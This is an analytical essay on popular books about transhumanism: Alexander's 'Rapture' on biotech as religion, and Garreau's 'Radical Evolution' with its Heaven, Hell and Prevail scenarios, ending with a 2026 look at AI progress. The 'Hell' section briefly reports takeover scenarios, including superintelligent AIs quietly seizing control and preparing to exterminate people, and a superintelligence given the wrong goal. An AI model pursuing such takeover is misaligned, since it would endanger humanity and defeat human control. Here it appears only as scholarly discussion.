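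West had been a creationist before he became a biologist. Elliott explains the science behind West's first company, Geron, while discussing a second book, Stephen Hall's *Merchants of Immortality*. In the 1960s Leonard Hayflick showed that human cells in a dish divide only about fifty times before they degenerate. Their telomeres shorten with each division, and an enzyme called telomerase can rebuild them. Geron, founded in 1992, worked on telomerase, and investors wondered whether removing the limit on cell division might also remove the limit on human lifespan. But the limit on cells in a dish may not be what ages a whole body, and most cancer cells already use telomerase to escape it.

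West later ran Advanced Cell Technology, evidently the company that "reportedly cloned the first human cell", according to the paperback's description on the bookseller Schweitzer's site. Cloning mattered to life extension because it might supply tissue. A biologist puts the nucleus of a patient's cell into an egg without a nucleus, and the resulting embryo could yield stem cells that match the patient's genes. Doctors might then grow replacement parts that the patient's body would not reject. But Alexander wrote that there was "very little evidence" that embryonic stem cells would provide the miracles scientists had advertised, at least for the time being, and he reported that developmental biologists feared a backlash when the public noticed this.

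Elliott thought *Rapture* a worthy successor to *Great Mambo Chicken*, with the same wicked humour and bafflement at its subjects' hubris. In Alexander's opening paragraph, Ralph Merkle, who had also appeared in Regis's book, admits that there might be side effects to dunking a corpse in liquid nitrogen "like a Krispy Kreme into a cup of Kona". But Elliott thought comedy was harder for Alexander than for Regis, who had garage rockets and chickens in centrifuges. Alexander had Haseltine, who is "too serious to play the comic role", so Alexander had to find his comedy in people at the edges of the business. One was Claude Vorilhon, founder of the Raelian religion, who said space aliens had told him that the risen Jesus was a clone. Another was the billionaire John Sperling, who gave biologists at Texas A&M University generous sums to clone his dog, Missy.

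A man who builds a rocket in his garage risks mostly his own money and life, but a company that sells shares on the strength of a cure needs other people to believe in it. An amused reporter may not ask enough about what those people are buying. In Elliott's reading, Hall did ask, and showed how commercial interests had changed the biologists and how little the companies' ethics boards had restrained them. West told Hall that one ethicist's opinion simply stood against another's, and that the answer "all depends on who you pick".

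Alexander also wrote about the money. One of his subjects was Wallace Steinberg, a "big, blustering salesman" and former pharmaceutical executive who wanted to be "the gene Rockefeller" and to live forever. Steinberg died in 1995 at 61, perhaps by choking on his false teeth. Marvin Olasky retells this in *Birth of the biotech religion*, a review for the Christian magazine WORLD. He took *Rapture* for an amusing tour of an industry full of con men, some of whom had conned themselves. Dvorsky read it as a portrait of transhumanists as "important pilgrims for our times". Publishers Weekly's *RAPTURE* described it as a sympathetic, nuanced account. Marie Jones (2003), reviewing it for Curled Up With a Good Book, noted that Alexander also gave the opponents' arguments, and was more amused than excited by the book.

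Dvorsky, who knew the movement best, found Alexander accurate but complained that he hurried through the influences before the twentieth century, ignored the Jesuit Pierre Teilhard de Chardin and never mentioned the World Transhumanist Association, which promoted transhumanism as part of progressive democracy. The last omission affects the argument most, because a reader who isn't told about the association could easily take the Extropians' preference for markets to be the politics of transhumanism as a whole. That preference would also seem to suit a book about entrepreneurs.

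### Is it a religion?

Alexander's subtitle is *How Biotech Became the New Religion*. In Christian belief the Rapture is the moment when Christ gathers up the faithful, and Alexander uses the word for biotechnology freeing people from disease, ageing and death. Others had made the comparison before him. Alex Heard, a *Wired* editor, featured More and Vita-More prominently in a chapter on life extension in his 1999 book *Apocalypse Pretty Soon*, which also covered Christian prophecy, UFOs and out-of-body travel. McFadzean (1999), in *Fwd*, passed on a letter in which Heard cheerfully recommended the book to the Extropians. They had already made the joke themselves. According to Williams (1999), in *On our way to the technorapture*, a review of Heard's book in the business magazine *Red Herring*, they called what they expected by the 2030s "the technorapture".

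The comparison with religion rests first on consolation. Alexander asks what people who don't believe in God or heaven are supposed to do when they face death. Richard Cutler, a scientist at the National Institute on Aging, gave him one answer: "If you are not religious, then you see biotech as a hope." The alternative, Cutler said, was to sit in a French café, depressed and drinking absinthe.

*Biotechnology as religion* (Turner, 2004), a commentary in *Nature Biotechnology*, starts from Alexander's book and makes the argument more formally. Many religions teach that death is not the end of the person. Biotechnology now offers some people the same assurance, but promises eternity on earth, in a renewable body. It also has prophets, evangelists and rapt audiences. Turner, a bioethicist, concludes that it works as a "surrogate" religion and can do harm as one, because trusting people buy anti-ageing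 products that do nothing and sick people expect cures that are not coming.

More had told Erik Davis that Extropians expected no paradise, which he called "an old myth for those weary of living". His objection applies here too, and Alexander agreed with him on that point. Even if the bio-utopians abolished disease and death, Alexander wrote, people a thousand years from now would "wish they felt as good at 520 as they did at 350". They would be disappointed when their children became artists instead of lawyers, and they would still hate each other.

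The objection therefore succeeds against anyone who says that Extropians believe in heaven on earth. It does not answer Turner's main point, because a doctrine can deny that death is final without promising that life will be pleasant, and the Extropians' own Principles list an indefinite lifespan first among their biological aims. Max More's warning about a "Future Rapture" also showed that he knew some believers fitted the description.

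Turner's point isn't enough to show that the hope is religious, though, because vaccines and antibiotics also relieve the fear of death. Wilmut credits them with part of the gain in lifespan since his great-grandparents' day. The hope would be religious if people held it without evidence or refused to give it up, and the Extropians denied doing either. In their FAQ, they say they dropped the word "Extropianism" partly because an "ism" can become dogma, and that they revise their Principles. They also say nobody should look for posthumanity as an "extraterrestrial or divine gift", which separates them from Vorilhon's Raelians, whom Alexander put in the same book. The FAQ also includes the question of why some journalists call technology "the new religion", but the institute left the answer blank.

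Cryonics is the hardest case, since it promises something very like resurrection. The FAQ defends it with a table, popularized by Merkle, of the four possible outcomes of signing up or not and of cryonics working or not. The person lives only if they sign up and cryonics works. The reasoning resembles Pascal's wager that it is prudent to believe in God, since both argue for taking a bet without proof that it will succeed. But the table leaves out the cost of signing up and the probability that cryonics works.

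The FAQ calls the chance of revival "small but finite". It says that most of the freezing damage visible under a microscope consists of large cracks between cells that fit back together like a jigsaw puzzle, so a precise enough technology might repair them. Wilmut thought cryonics was pointless. He wrote that cells begin to degenerate within minutes of death and that nobody had a procedure for storing even small pieces of tissue, let alone a head. Molecular repair would have to undo both kinds of damage. Merkle proposed testing cryonics by freezing a number of patients, waiting 150 years and counting how many of them doctors could revive. Anyone who signed up in 2003 had to decide before the result was known, and so had to trust in future technology.

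In *Transcending the Animal*, the philosopher Hopkins (2005) argues that religion and transhumanism both begin as reactions against an "animal account" of the human condition, a deflating description that satisfies many secular humanists. He does not equate the two. Hopkins's argument fits Cutler's remark better than the word "religion" does, because Cutler was describing a dissatisfaction that different people answer in different ways.

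The religious label was also useful in disputes unrelated to immortality. GMWatch, a group that campaigns against genetically modified crops, reposted Turner's commentary with an introduction mocking three scientists for claiming that biotechnology has "seemingly limitless potential" to solve health problems and increase crop yields. The scientists had not promised eternal life, but GMWatch used the charge of religion to dismiss them without discussing the crops.

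### Where the machines went

Alexander himself had confidence in the biology. Fight Aging!'s *An Interview With Brian Alexander* (2004) quotes him telling *US News* that life extension "already exists", because scientists had made laboratory animals live up to six times longer than normal. Doing the same for people would take a long time, he said, but "it will eventually be done". The animal experiments had already been carried out, but his claim about people was a bold forecast, since a method that works in a short-lived animal may do far less in a person. Still, Alexander could visit the laboratories and ask when the treatments would arrive, while there was no superintelligence for him to see.

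It is harder to establish whether Alexander discussed a singularity in the book. Olasky explains the title by saying that biotech pioneers foresee a world-shaking change, "the Singularity, some call it", in which computer minds link up in a new world consciousness. The wording is Olasky's, and it describes something like Vinge's waking computer networks, without the intelligence explosion. He was reviewing six books together, including a debate between Kurzweil and his critics, and may have taken the idea from there. Publishers Weekly explains the title as the moment when humans take full control of their biology, and does not mention computers. Turner writes that enthusiasts often add "fantasies" about artificial intelligence and downloaded minds to their biological hopes, but he cites two other books along with Alexander's.

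Dvorsky's complaints also do not establish whether Rapture covered the Singularity or superintelligence. Neither is on his list of what Alexander left out, but he may have found them in the book, or he may not have expected them in a book about biotechnology. Reviewers report what interests them, so their silence is poor evidence that Alexander never mentioned Vinge, Kurzweil or intelligent machines. It does suggest that readers did not remember the book for its coverage of such machines.

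Arguments about superintelligent machines were already available to reporters by then. Four years before *Rapture*, Williams fairly summarised Vinge's argument in *Red Herring*, including the intelligence explosion, and called the Extropians "almost conservative" by comparison. He also described Moravec's new book, *Robot*, in which machines take every human job and taxes on robot-run companies support humanity for a time, until the taxes drive the companies off the planet. Humans who want to exceed their biology must give up their legal standing, take a severance payment and leave Earth too. The exiles then turn the matter around them into computers. Williams admired the book but said he only just understood the ending. He doubted that any of this was inevitable, and thought that six billion human brains should not submit to "a vague notion of inevitability".

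Biotechnology also had opponents, which gave reporters a dispute to cover. The paperback's description lists conservative Republicans, the Christian right and the Greens as a "strange coalition" that Alexander called bio-Luddites. The dispute was over stem cells and cloning, which Congress could fund or ban.

Rapture's focus on biology affects Alexander's central judgement. He argued that there would be "no posthuman future" because people would remain envious and quarrelsome however long they lived. That is persuasive about a healthy man of 520 who has the same brain as his ancestors. But the Extropians' FAQ defines posthumans as beings who have overcome the psychological as well as the biological limits of evolution, and suggests that some might have no biological parts at all. It claims only that they would have "greater potential for good or bad", not that they would be kinder. Alexander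 assumes that human nature is fixed, which would no longer be true if minds changed in the ways Moravec and Vinge described.

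## How did Joel Garreau present the Singularity to general readers?

Garreau's *Radical Evolution* (2005) is about whether technology could change human nature. Garreau was a reporter and editor at *The Washington Post* whose earlier books were about the regions of North America and its new suburbs. In the prologue, *The Future of Human Nature*, he says he is not writing for the "90-percent-male alpha-geek population" that reads *Wired*, where Regis and Alexander had both reported on the Extropians. He had in mind people like Olga, who ran a laundry he used in San Francisco. He decided that they cared about relationships and what it means to be human, not about gadgets.

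Garreau chose not to open with a monkey at Duke University that could move objects with her thoughts, because he thought readers would care more about a teenager in a wheelchair whose life the same technology might change. A review essay in The New Atlantis objected that stories about disabled people win sympathy for the research, and that this sympathy then carries over to enhancing healthy people, which needs a separate argument.

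The prologue also imagines the reader's daughter home from law school fifteen years later. Some of her classmates, the "Enhanced", have total recall, go a week without sleep and exchange thoughts silently. They call her a "Natural" because she has declined the technology, and they call people who cannot afford it "The Rest". Garreau says the scene is a fair picture of what might follow if engineering already under way succeeded, but not a prediction.

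### The Curve

Garreau groups the relevant technologies as GRIN: genetics, robotics, information technology and nanotechnology. Each speeds up the others, and he calls the resulting exponential growth "The Curve". He models it on Moore's Law, which he states as a doubling in the power of information technology every 18 months. In a later article, *Get Smart*, he compares this doubling to a staircase in which each step is as tall as all the previous steps combined.

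Suppose a computer's power starts at 1 and doubles every 18 months. It reaches 4 after three years and 1,024 after fifteen years, or ten doublings. The last doubling adds 512, slightly more than the 511 added by the previous nine combined.

Garreau concludes that the past 20 years are a guide to the next eight at best, and the past 50 to the next 14. Neither figure fits an 18-month doubling, under which the next 18 months would bring about as much change as the past 20 years. The eight-year figure fits a pace of change that doubles every ten years. In that case, the past 20 years contain about 11 years of change at today's pace, and the next eight years would match that because the pace keeps rising. The past 50 years contain about 14 years of change at today's pace, but at a rising pace that much change would take less than ten years. The 14-year figure therefore seems to leave out the acceleration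 that the eight-year figure includes.

It is also doubtful that all four technologies follow such a curve. In the review *Odysseans of the Twenty-First Century*, the biologist Bradley (2007) pointed out that objective data existed only for information technology. Garreau also extends The Curve back through history. In *A Prophetic Seer Potentiating Us in the Present*, Thompson (2007) quotes Garreau's list of intervals: 4,000 years from writing to the Roman Empire, 1,800 to the Industrial Age, 169 to the Moon landing and 20 to the Information Age. But these intervals depend on which events Garreau selected, and people tend to remember more milestones from recent times.

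### Two definitions of the Singularity

Garreau defines the Singularity partly by how it would feel. He calls it "a metaphor for mind-boggling social change", a time when "our everyday world stops making sense" because The Curve "goes almost straight up". An exponential curve has no particular point where it turns almost vertical, since every doubling multiplies by the same amount, and how steep it looks depends on the scale of the graph. Society could also become bewildering even if no machine were more intelligent than a person.

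The book's second definition is closer to Vinge's. Bostrom (2005), reviewing the book in Scientific American's *The Future of Humankind*, quotes a "Singularity Scenario" in which unstoppable technological change leads "before 2030, to the creation of greater-than-human intelligence". That intelligence then improves itself too fast for people to comprehend. Garreau had interviewed Vinge, and the date matches the end of the range Vinge gave in 1993. Thompson's page references show that Garreau also presented I. J. Good's argument, in which an "ultra intelligent critter" sets off the "intelligence explosion".

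Bostrom complained that Garreau had not separated his scenarios carefully, so it was unclear whether they were all alternatives. The Curve and the Singularity are better understood as possible causes, and Heaven and Hell as possible results. In a third possible result, Prevail, people keep enough control to avoid both Heaven and Hell.

### Heaven

The inventor Ray Kurzweil represents the Heaven Scenario, in which something "far more grand" replaces humanity within two generations. A summary of Garreau's talk on the book, reproduced in *Joel Garreau on human enhancements* (Nova, 2005), lists disease, suffering, stupidity and possibly death among the things Kurzweil expected technology to conquer. Anyone who stayed healthy for another 20 years might become effectively immortal, because medicine would be advancing so quickly by then. The scenario assumes progress in computing will bring all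 this about without anyone steering it.

Garreau lists common use of the phrase "The Singularity" as an early sign of his Heaven scenario. This is a poor test, because people can talk about an event that never happens or that they dread.

Jaron Lanier, a computer scientist best known for his work on virtual reality, raised the main technical objection in the book. He argued that software, unlike chips, does not follow Moore's Law, and that large programs become less reliable as they grow. Garreau gives Kurzweil's reply in *Prevail*, the chapter on Lanier. In 1985 Kurzweil's company sold speech-recognition software with a 1,000-word vocabulary for $5,000, and by the turn of the century more accurate software with a 100,000-word vocabulary sold for $50. Kurzweil estimated that the value of software in general doubled every six years.

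The growth in his example is much faster than his estimate. The price per word fell from $5 to a twentieth of a cent, a factor of 10,000 in about 15 years, so it halved roughly every 14 months. A larger vocabulary at a lower price is an improvement, but it does not show that software was getting closer to general intelligence.

Yarris (2005), in *Can technology make us superhuman*, was more concerned about politics. She had reviewed Garreau's book that July and was now reviewing Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near*, which put the Singularity in 2045. Hurricane Katrina had just flooded New Orleans, and Yarris wrote that the technology to prevent much of the damage already existed but had gone unused for political and economic reasons. She thought Kurzweil had not shown that what was technically possible would also be affordable or politically feasible.

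The essay in The New Atlantis instead criticized Garreau for giving little attention to the possibility that technology's success might itself be hellish. In his scheme, Hell results from technology failing or getting out of control, and Heaven from technology working as its advocates hope. The clearest example of such a success is the replacement of humanity, which Garreau puts in Heaven although many readers would consider it a catastrophe.

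### Hell

Garreau's main figure for the Hell Scenario is Bill Joy, who had called for giving up some lines of research. Max More had replied to Joy on behalf of the Extropians. In *Why the future doesn't need us*, published in Wired in April 2000, Joy (2000) traces his alarm to the autumn of 1998, when he met Kurzweil by chance in a hotel bar at a conference and then read Kurzweil's account of a future in which people merge with machines. He writes that he was most troubled by a passage that begins by supposing that computer scientists build machines able to do everything better than people can.

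Joy accepted Kurzweil's view of how fast technology was advancing, but expected its power to reach people who would misuse it. In the optimistic version of Garreau's Hell scenario, humanity goes extinct within 20 to 25 years. In the pessimistic version, all life on Earth does. Garreau's early sign of Hell is that "almost unimaginably bad things are happening", killing large parts of the human race or the biosphere at an accelerating pace. This sign would come too late to serve as a warning, because the catastrophe would already have begun.

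Most accounts of the scenario describe misuse or runaway replicators, not a machine pursuing its own goals. Thompson quotes Garreau on technology reaching "the hands of psychopaths". Bradley describes engineered pathogens and self-replicating nanotechnology products that outcompete natural life. A later essay in Communications of the ACM, evidently Garreau's restatement of the book, blames "madmen or fools" and names deadly microbes and nanobots that devour energy.

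Only Cambias, in *Radical Evolution, by Joel Garreau*, mentions a machine takeover. In his summary of Hell, superintelligent AIs take over the world "in the background" and prepare to exterminate people. The book therefore probably includes a takeover, but it can't be central to the scenario if the other reviewers didn't notice it. None of the reviewers, including Bostrom himself, describes Bostrom's 1998 case of a superintelligence that does great harm because its makers gave it the wrong goal. Bostrom complained that Garreau had grouped very different fears together. Joy was afraid that people would die, while the bioethicist Leon Kass was afraid that they would lose their dignity by mastering their own nature.

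Ten years later, Garreau gave AI a much larger role. In *Stratfor on How Machines Could Affect Human Life*, Garreau (2015) describes a "Hell Prediction" about "satanic artificial intelligences", prompted by warnings from Elon Musk, Stephen Hawking and others. He adds, accurately, that Joy's essay had "included the AI apocalypse and more", but the short summaries of Hell from 2005 had left out the AI apocalypse.

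Garreau's use of personal details may also have drawn attention away from the argument. He reports that after the essay, Joy divorced, left Sun and put aside the book he was writing, and that "his affect was markedly flat". Cambias thought personal details like these fool readers into believing they understand someone's motives. They also have no bearing on whether Joy was right about pathogens.

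### Prevail

Lanier represents the Prevail Scenario, in which technology may follow a smooth curve but human history does not. Garreau compares the Heaven and Hell scenarios to the predictions of the Malthusians, who expected industrial development to end in starvation, but the problem turned out to be obesity. John Seely Brown and Paul Duguid had already made a similar reply to Joy in *Don't Count Society Out* (2001), where they argued that tunnel vision in technological prophecy makes a future driven by technology seem unavoidable.

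Lanier measured progress by the connections between people rather than between transistors. He traced these connections from speech and writing to the telephone and the internet, and expected them to increase steadily without reaching a Singularity. He was less afraid of brain implants than of people lowering themselves to suit their machines. Callers to an airline's automated booking line, for example, learn to use only the few words it can handle. Lanier thought that anyone who treated such a machine as a person was making themselves stupid.

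Garreau lists many signs that Prevail has begun, and they are of two kinds. Some involve people making choices:

- resistance to technological change has an effect worldwide;
- countries treat some enhancement technologies as worth stopping, as they prevented the use of nuclear weapons after 1945;
- researchers abandon work, or refuse money, that they consider too dangerous.

Others are failures of the technology, such as Moore's Law reaching a physical limit, software not keeping up with hardware, or inventions that seemed inevitable taking far longer than expected. These would delay Heaven and Hell but would not show that people had gained control. If the delays ended, people might be no better prepared.

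Garreau admits that unkind critics may say Prevail needs "a very large miracle". His evidence that people muddle through comes from Exodus, *Huckleberry Finn*, *Casablanca* and Britain's resistance to Nazi Germany. Several of these are fiction, and in the historical case people faced other people. Vinge's argument concerns opponents more intelligent than any human, and there is no evidence that stubbornness works against those. The essay in *Communications of the ACM* is even less reassuring. It suggests that other species may have taken control of their own evolution and failed, which could explain why we detect no life elsewhere in the universe.

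Cascio, who had known Garreau for about a decade and had advised him early in the project, thought he underplayed international competition as a driver of technology (*Remaking Ourselves*, 2006). This is a serious weakness in Prevail, because both Vinge and More thought bans would fail because of competition. Thompson, a professor of religion, accepted that people can shape their future but thought Garreau underestimated how selfishly they choose. He suggested two extra chapters, "Flounder" and "Limit".

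### The organised transhumanists

Garreau writes in the prologue that he reports the scenarios and tries not to advocate any of them. Several reviewers did not believe him. Cambias thought he was "stacking the deck" for Prevail, and wished the book had the wisecracking scepticism of *Great Mambo Chicken*. In the later essay, Garreau says openly that he roots for Prevail.

Garreau's treatment of the transhumanist movement supports these reviewers. He follows the three scenarios with a chapter called "Transcend", about transhumanists such as Bostrom, a co-founder of the World Transhumanist Association. Garreau asks him whether transcendence means touching the face of God or becoming God, and Bostrom answers that technology might help people reach "higher levels of moral excellence". According to Thompson, the chapter offers ways of controlling human evolution "in the fashion of The Prevail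 Scenario". Garreau therefore links the transhumanists to the future he prefers, although Kurzweil shares their aims of ending disease and greatly extending life.

Near the end of his book, Garreau suggests new rituals, including a liturgy for a person's first treatment to reverse ageing. Bostrom, a subject of the book, liked the idea in his review. Mike Darwin had likewise reviewed Regis's book, in which he was a subject.

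### The forecast in late 2026

Garreau wanted readers to consider all his scenarios instead of assuming one would come true. The Singularity Scenario nevertheless has a date, 2030, which is about three years away.

Vinge told Garreau that if people were "still plunking around with software in 2012 or 2015", it would be a very bad sign for anyone expecting the Singularity soon. Programmers were still writing software by hand in 2015, so the prediction seemed at first to have failed this test. The change Vinge expected had begun by 2026, about a decade late. Anthropic stated in an October 2026 securities filing that its model Claude had written over 90% of the company's code contributions in September, as Infobae reported in *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September...* (2026).

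Garreau's sign for Heaven, the spread of the phrase "The Singularity," came before a widespread fear of Hell. He wrote in 2015 that "Singularitarian utopianism" had been Silicon Valley's dominant prediction for almost a decade, but that the fashion had just turned to doom.

Evidence about the machines themselves is more useful. In parts of mathematics, they have now solved problems that the best human minds had failed to solve. Scott Aaronson's *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* reported in November 2026 that Anthropic and then OpenAI had released AI-written proofs that month of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of the P versus NP problem that had been open since the late 1970s. Both proofs have versions for Lean, a program that checks proofs. *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* (Matemáticas y sus fronteras, 2026) reports that Anthropic published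 a paper in December, signed by Claude, that settled that decades-old problem, and that a formal version passed computer proof checkers.

The intelligence explosion also requires machines to improve machines. OpenAI (2026), in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, examined tasks that researchers had given its agents and that would take a person two to four hours. It estimated that the agents completed 46% of these tasks unaided in October, up from 23% in March. They succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing code to serve models. The agents help substantially with AI research, and their contribution is growing quickly, but people still choose the tasks and do much of the work.

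Epoch AI, a research group, gave six recent models tasks from its own work and reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026) that none met the standard it expects of its staff on any task. The models reused existing ideas, relied on first attempts and struggled to pick out the most important findings. A system that can prove a famous theorem can therefore still fall short of a competent employee. In 2026, AI has "greater-than-human intelligence" in some fields but not others, and self-improvement too fast to comprehend has not begun. Even so, the date looks far more plausible than it did to most of Garreau's reviewers.

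Human enhancement has fallen much further behind. The daughter in the prologue would have been at law school around 2020, when none of her classmates had total recall or could go a week without sleep. Kurzweil's 20 years have also passed, and no one is effectively immortal. Bradley correctly warned that genetic and cellular technologies, the fields he knew, would change people gradually, through slow laboratory work. The Curve held best in information technology, the one field for which he said there were data.
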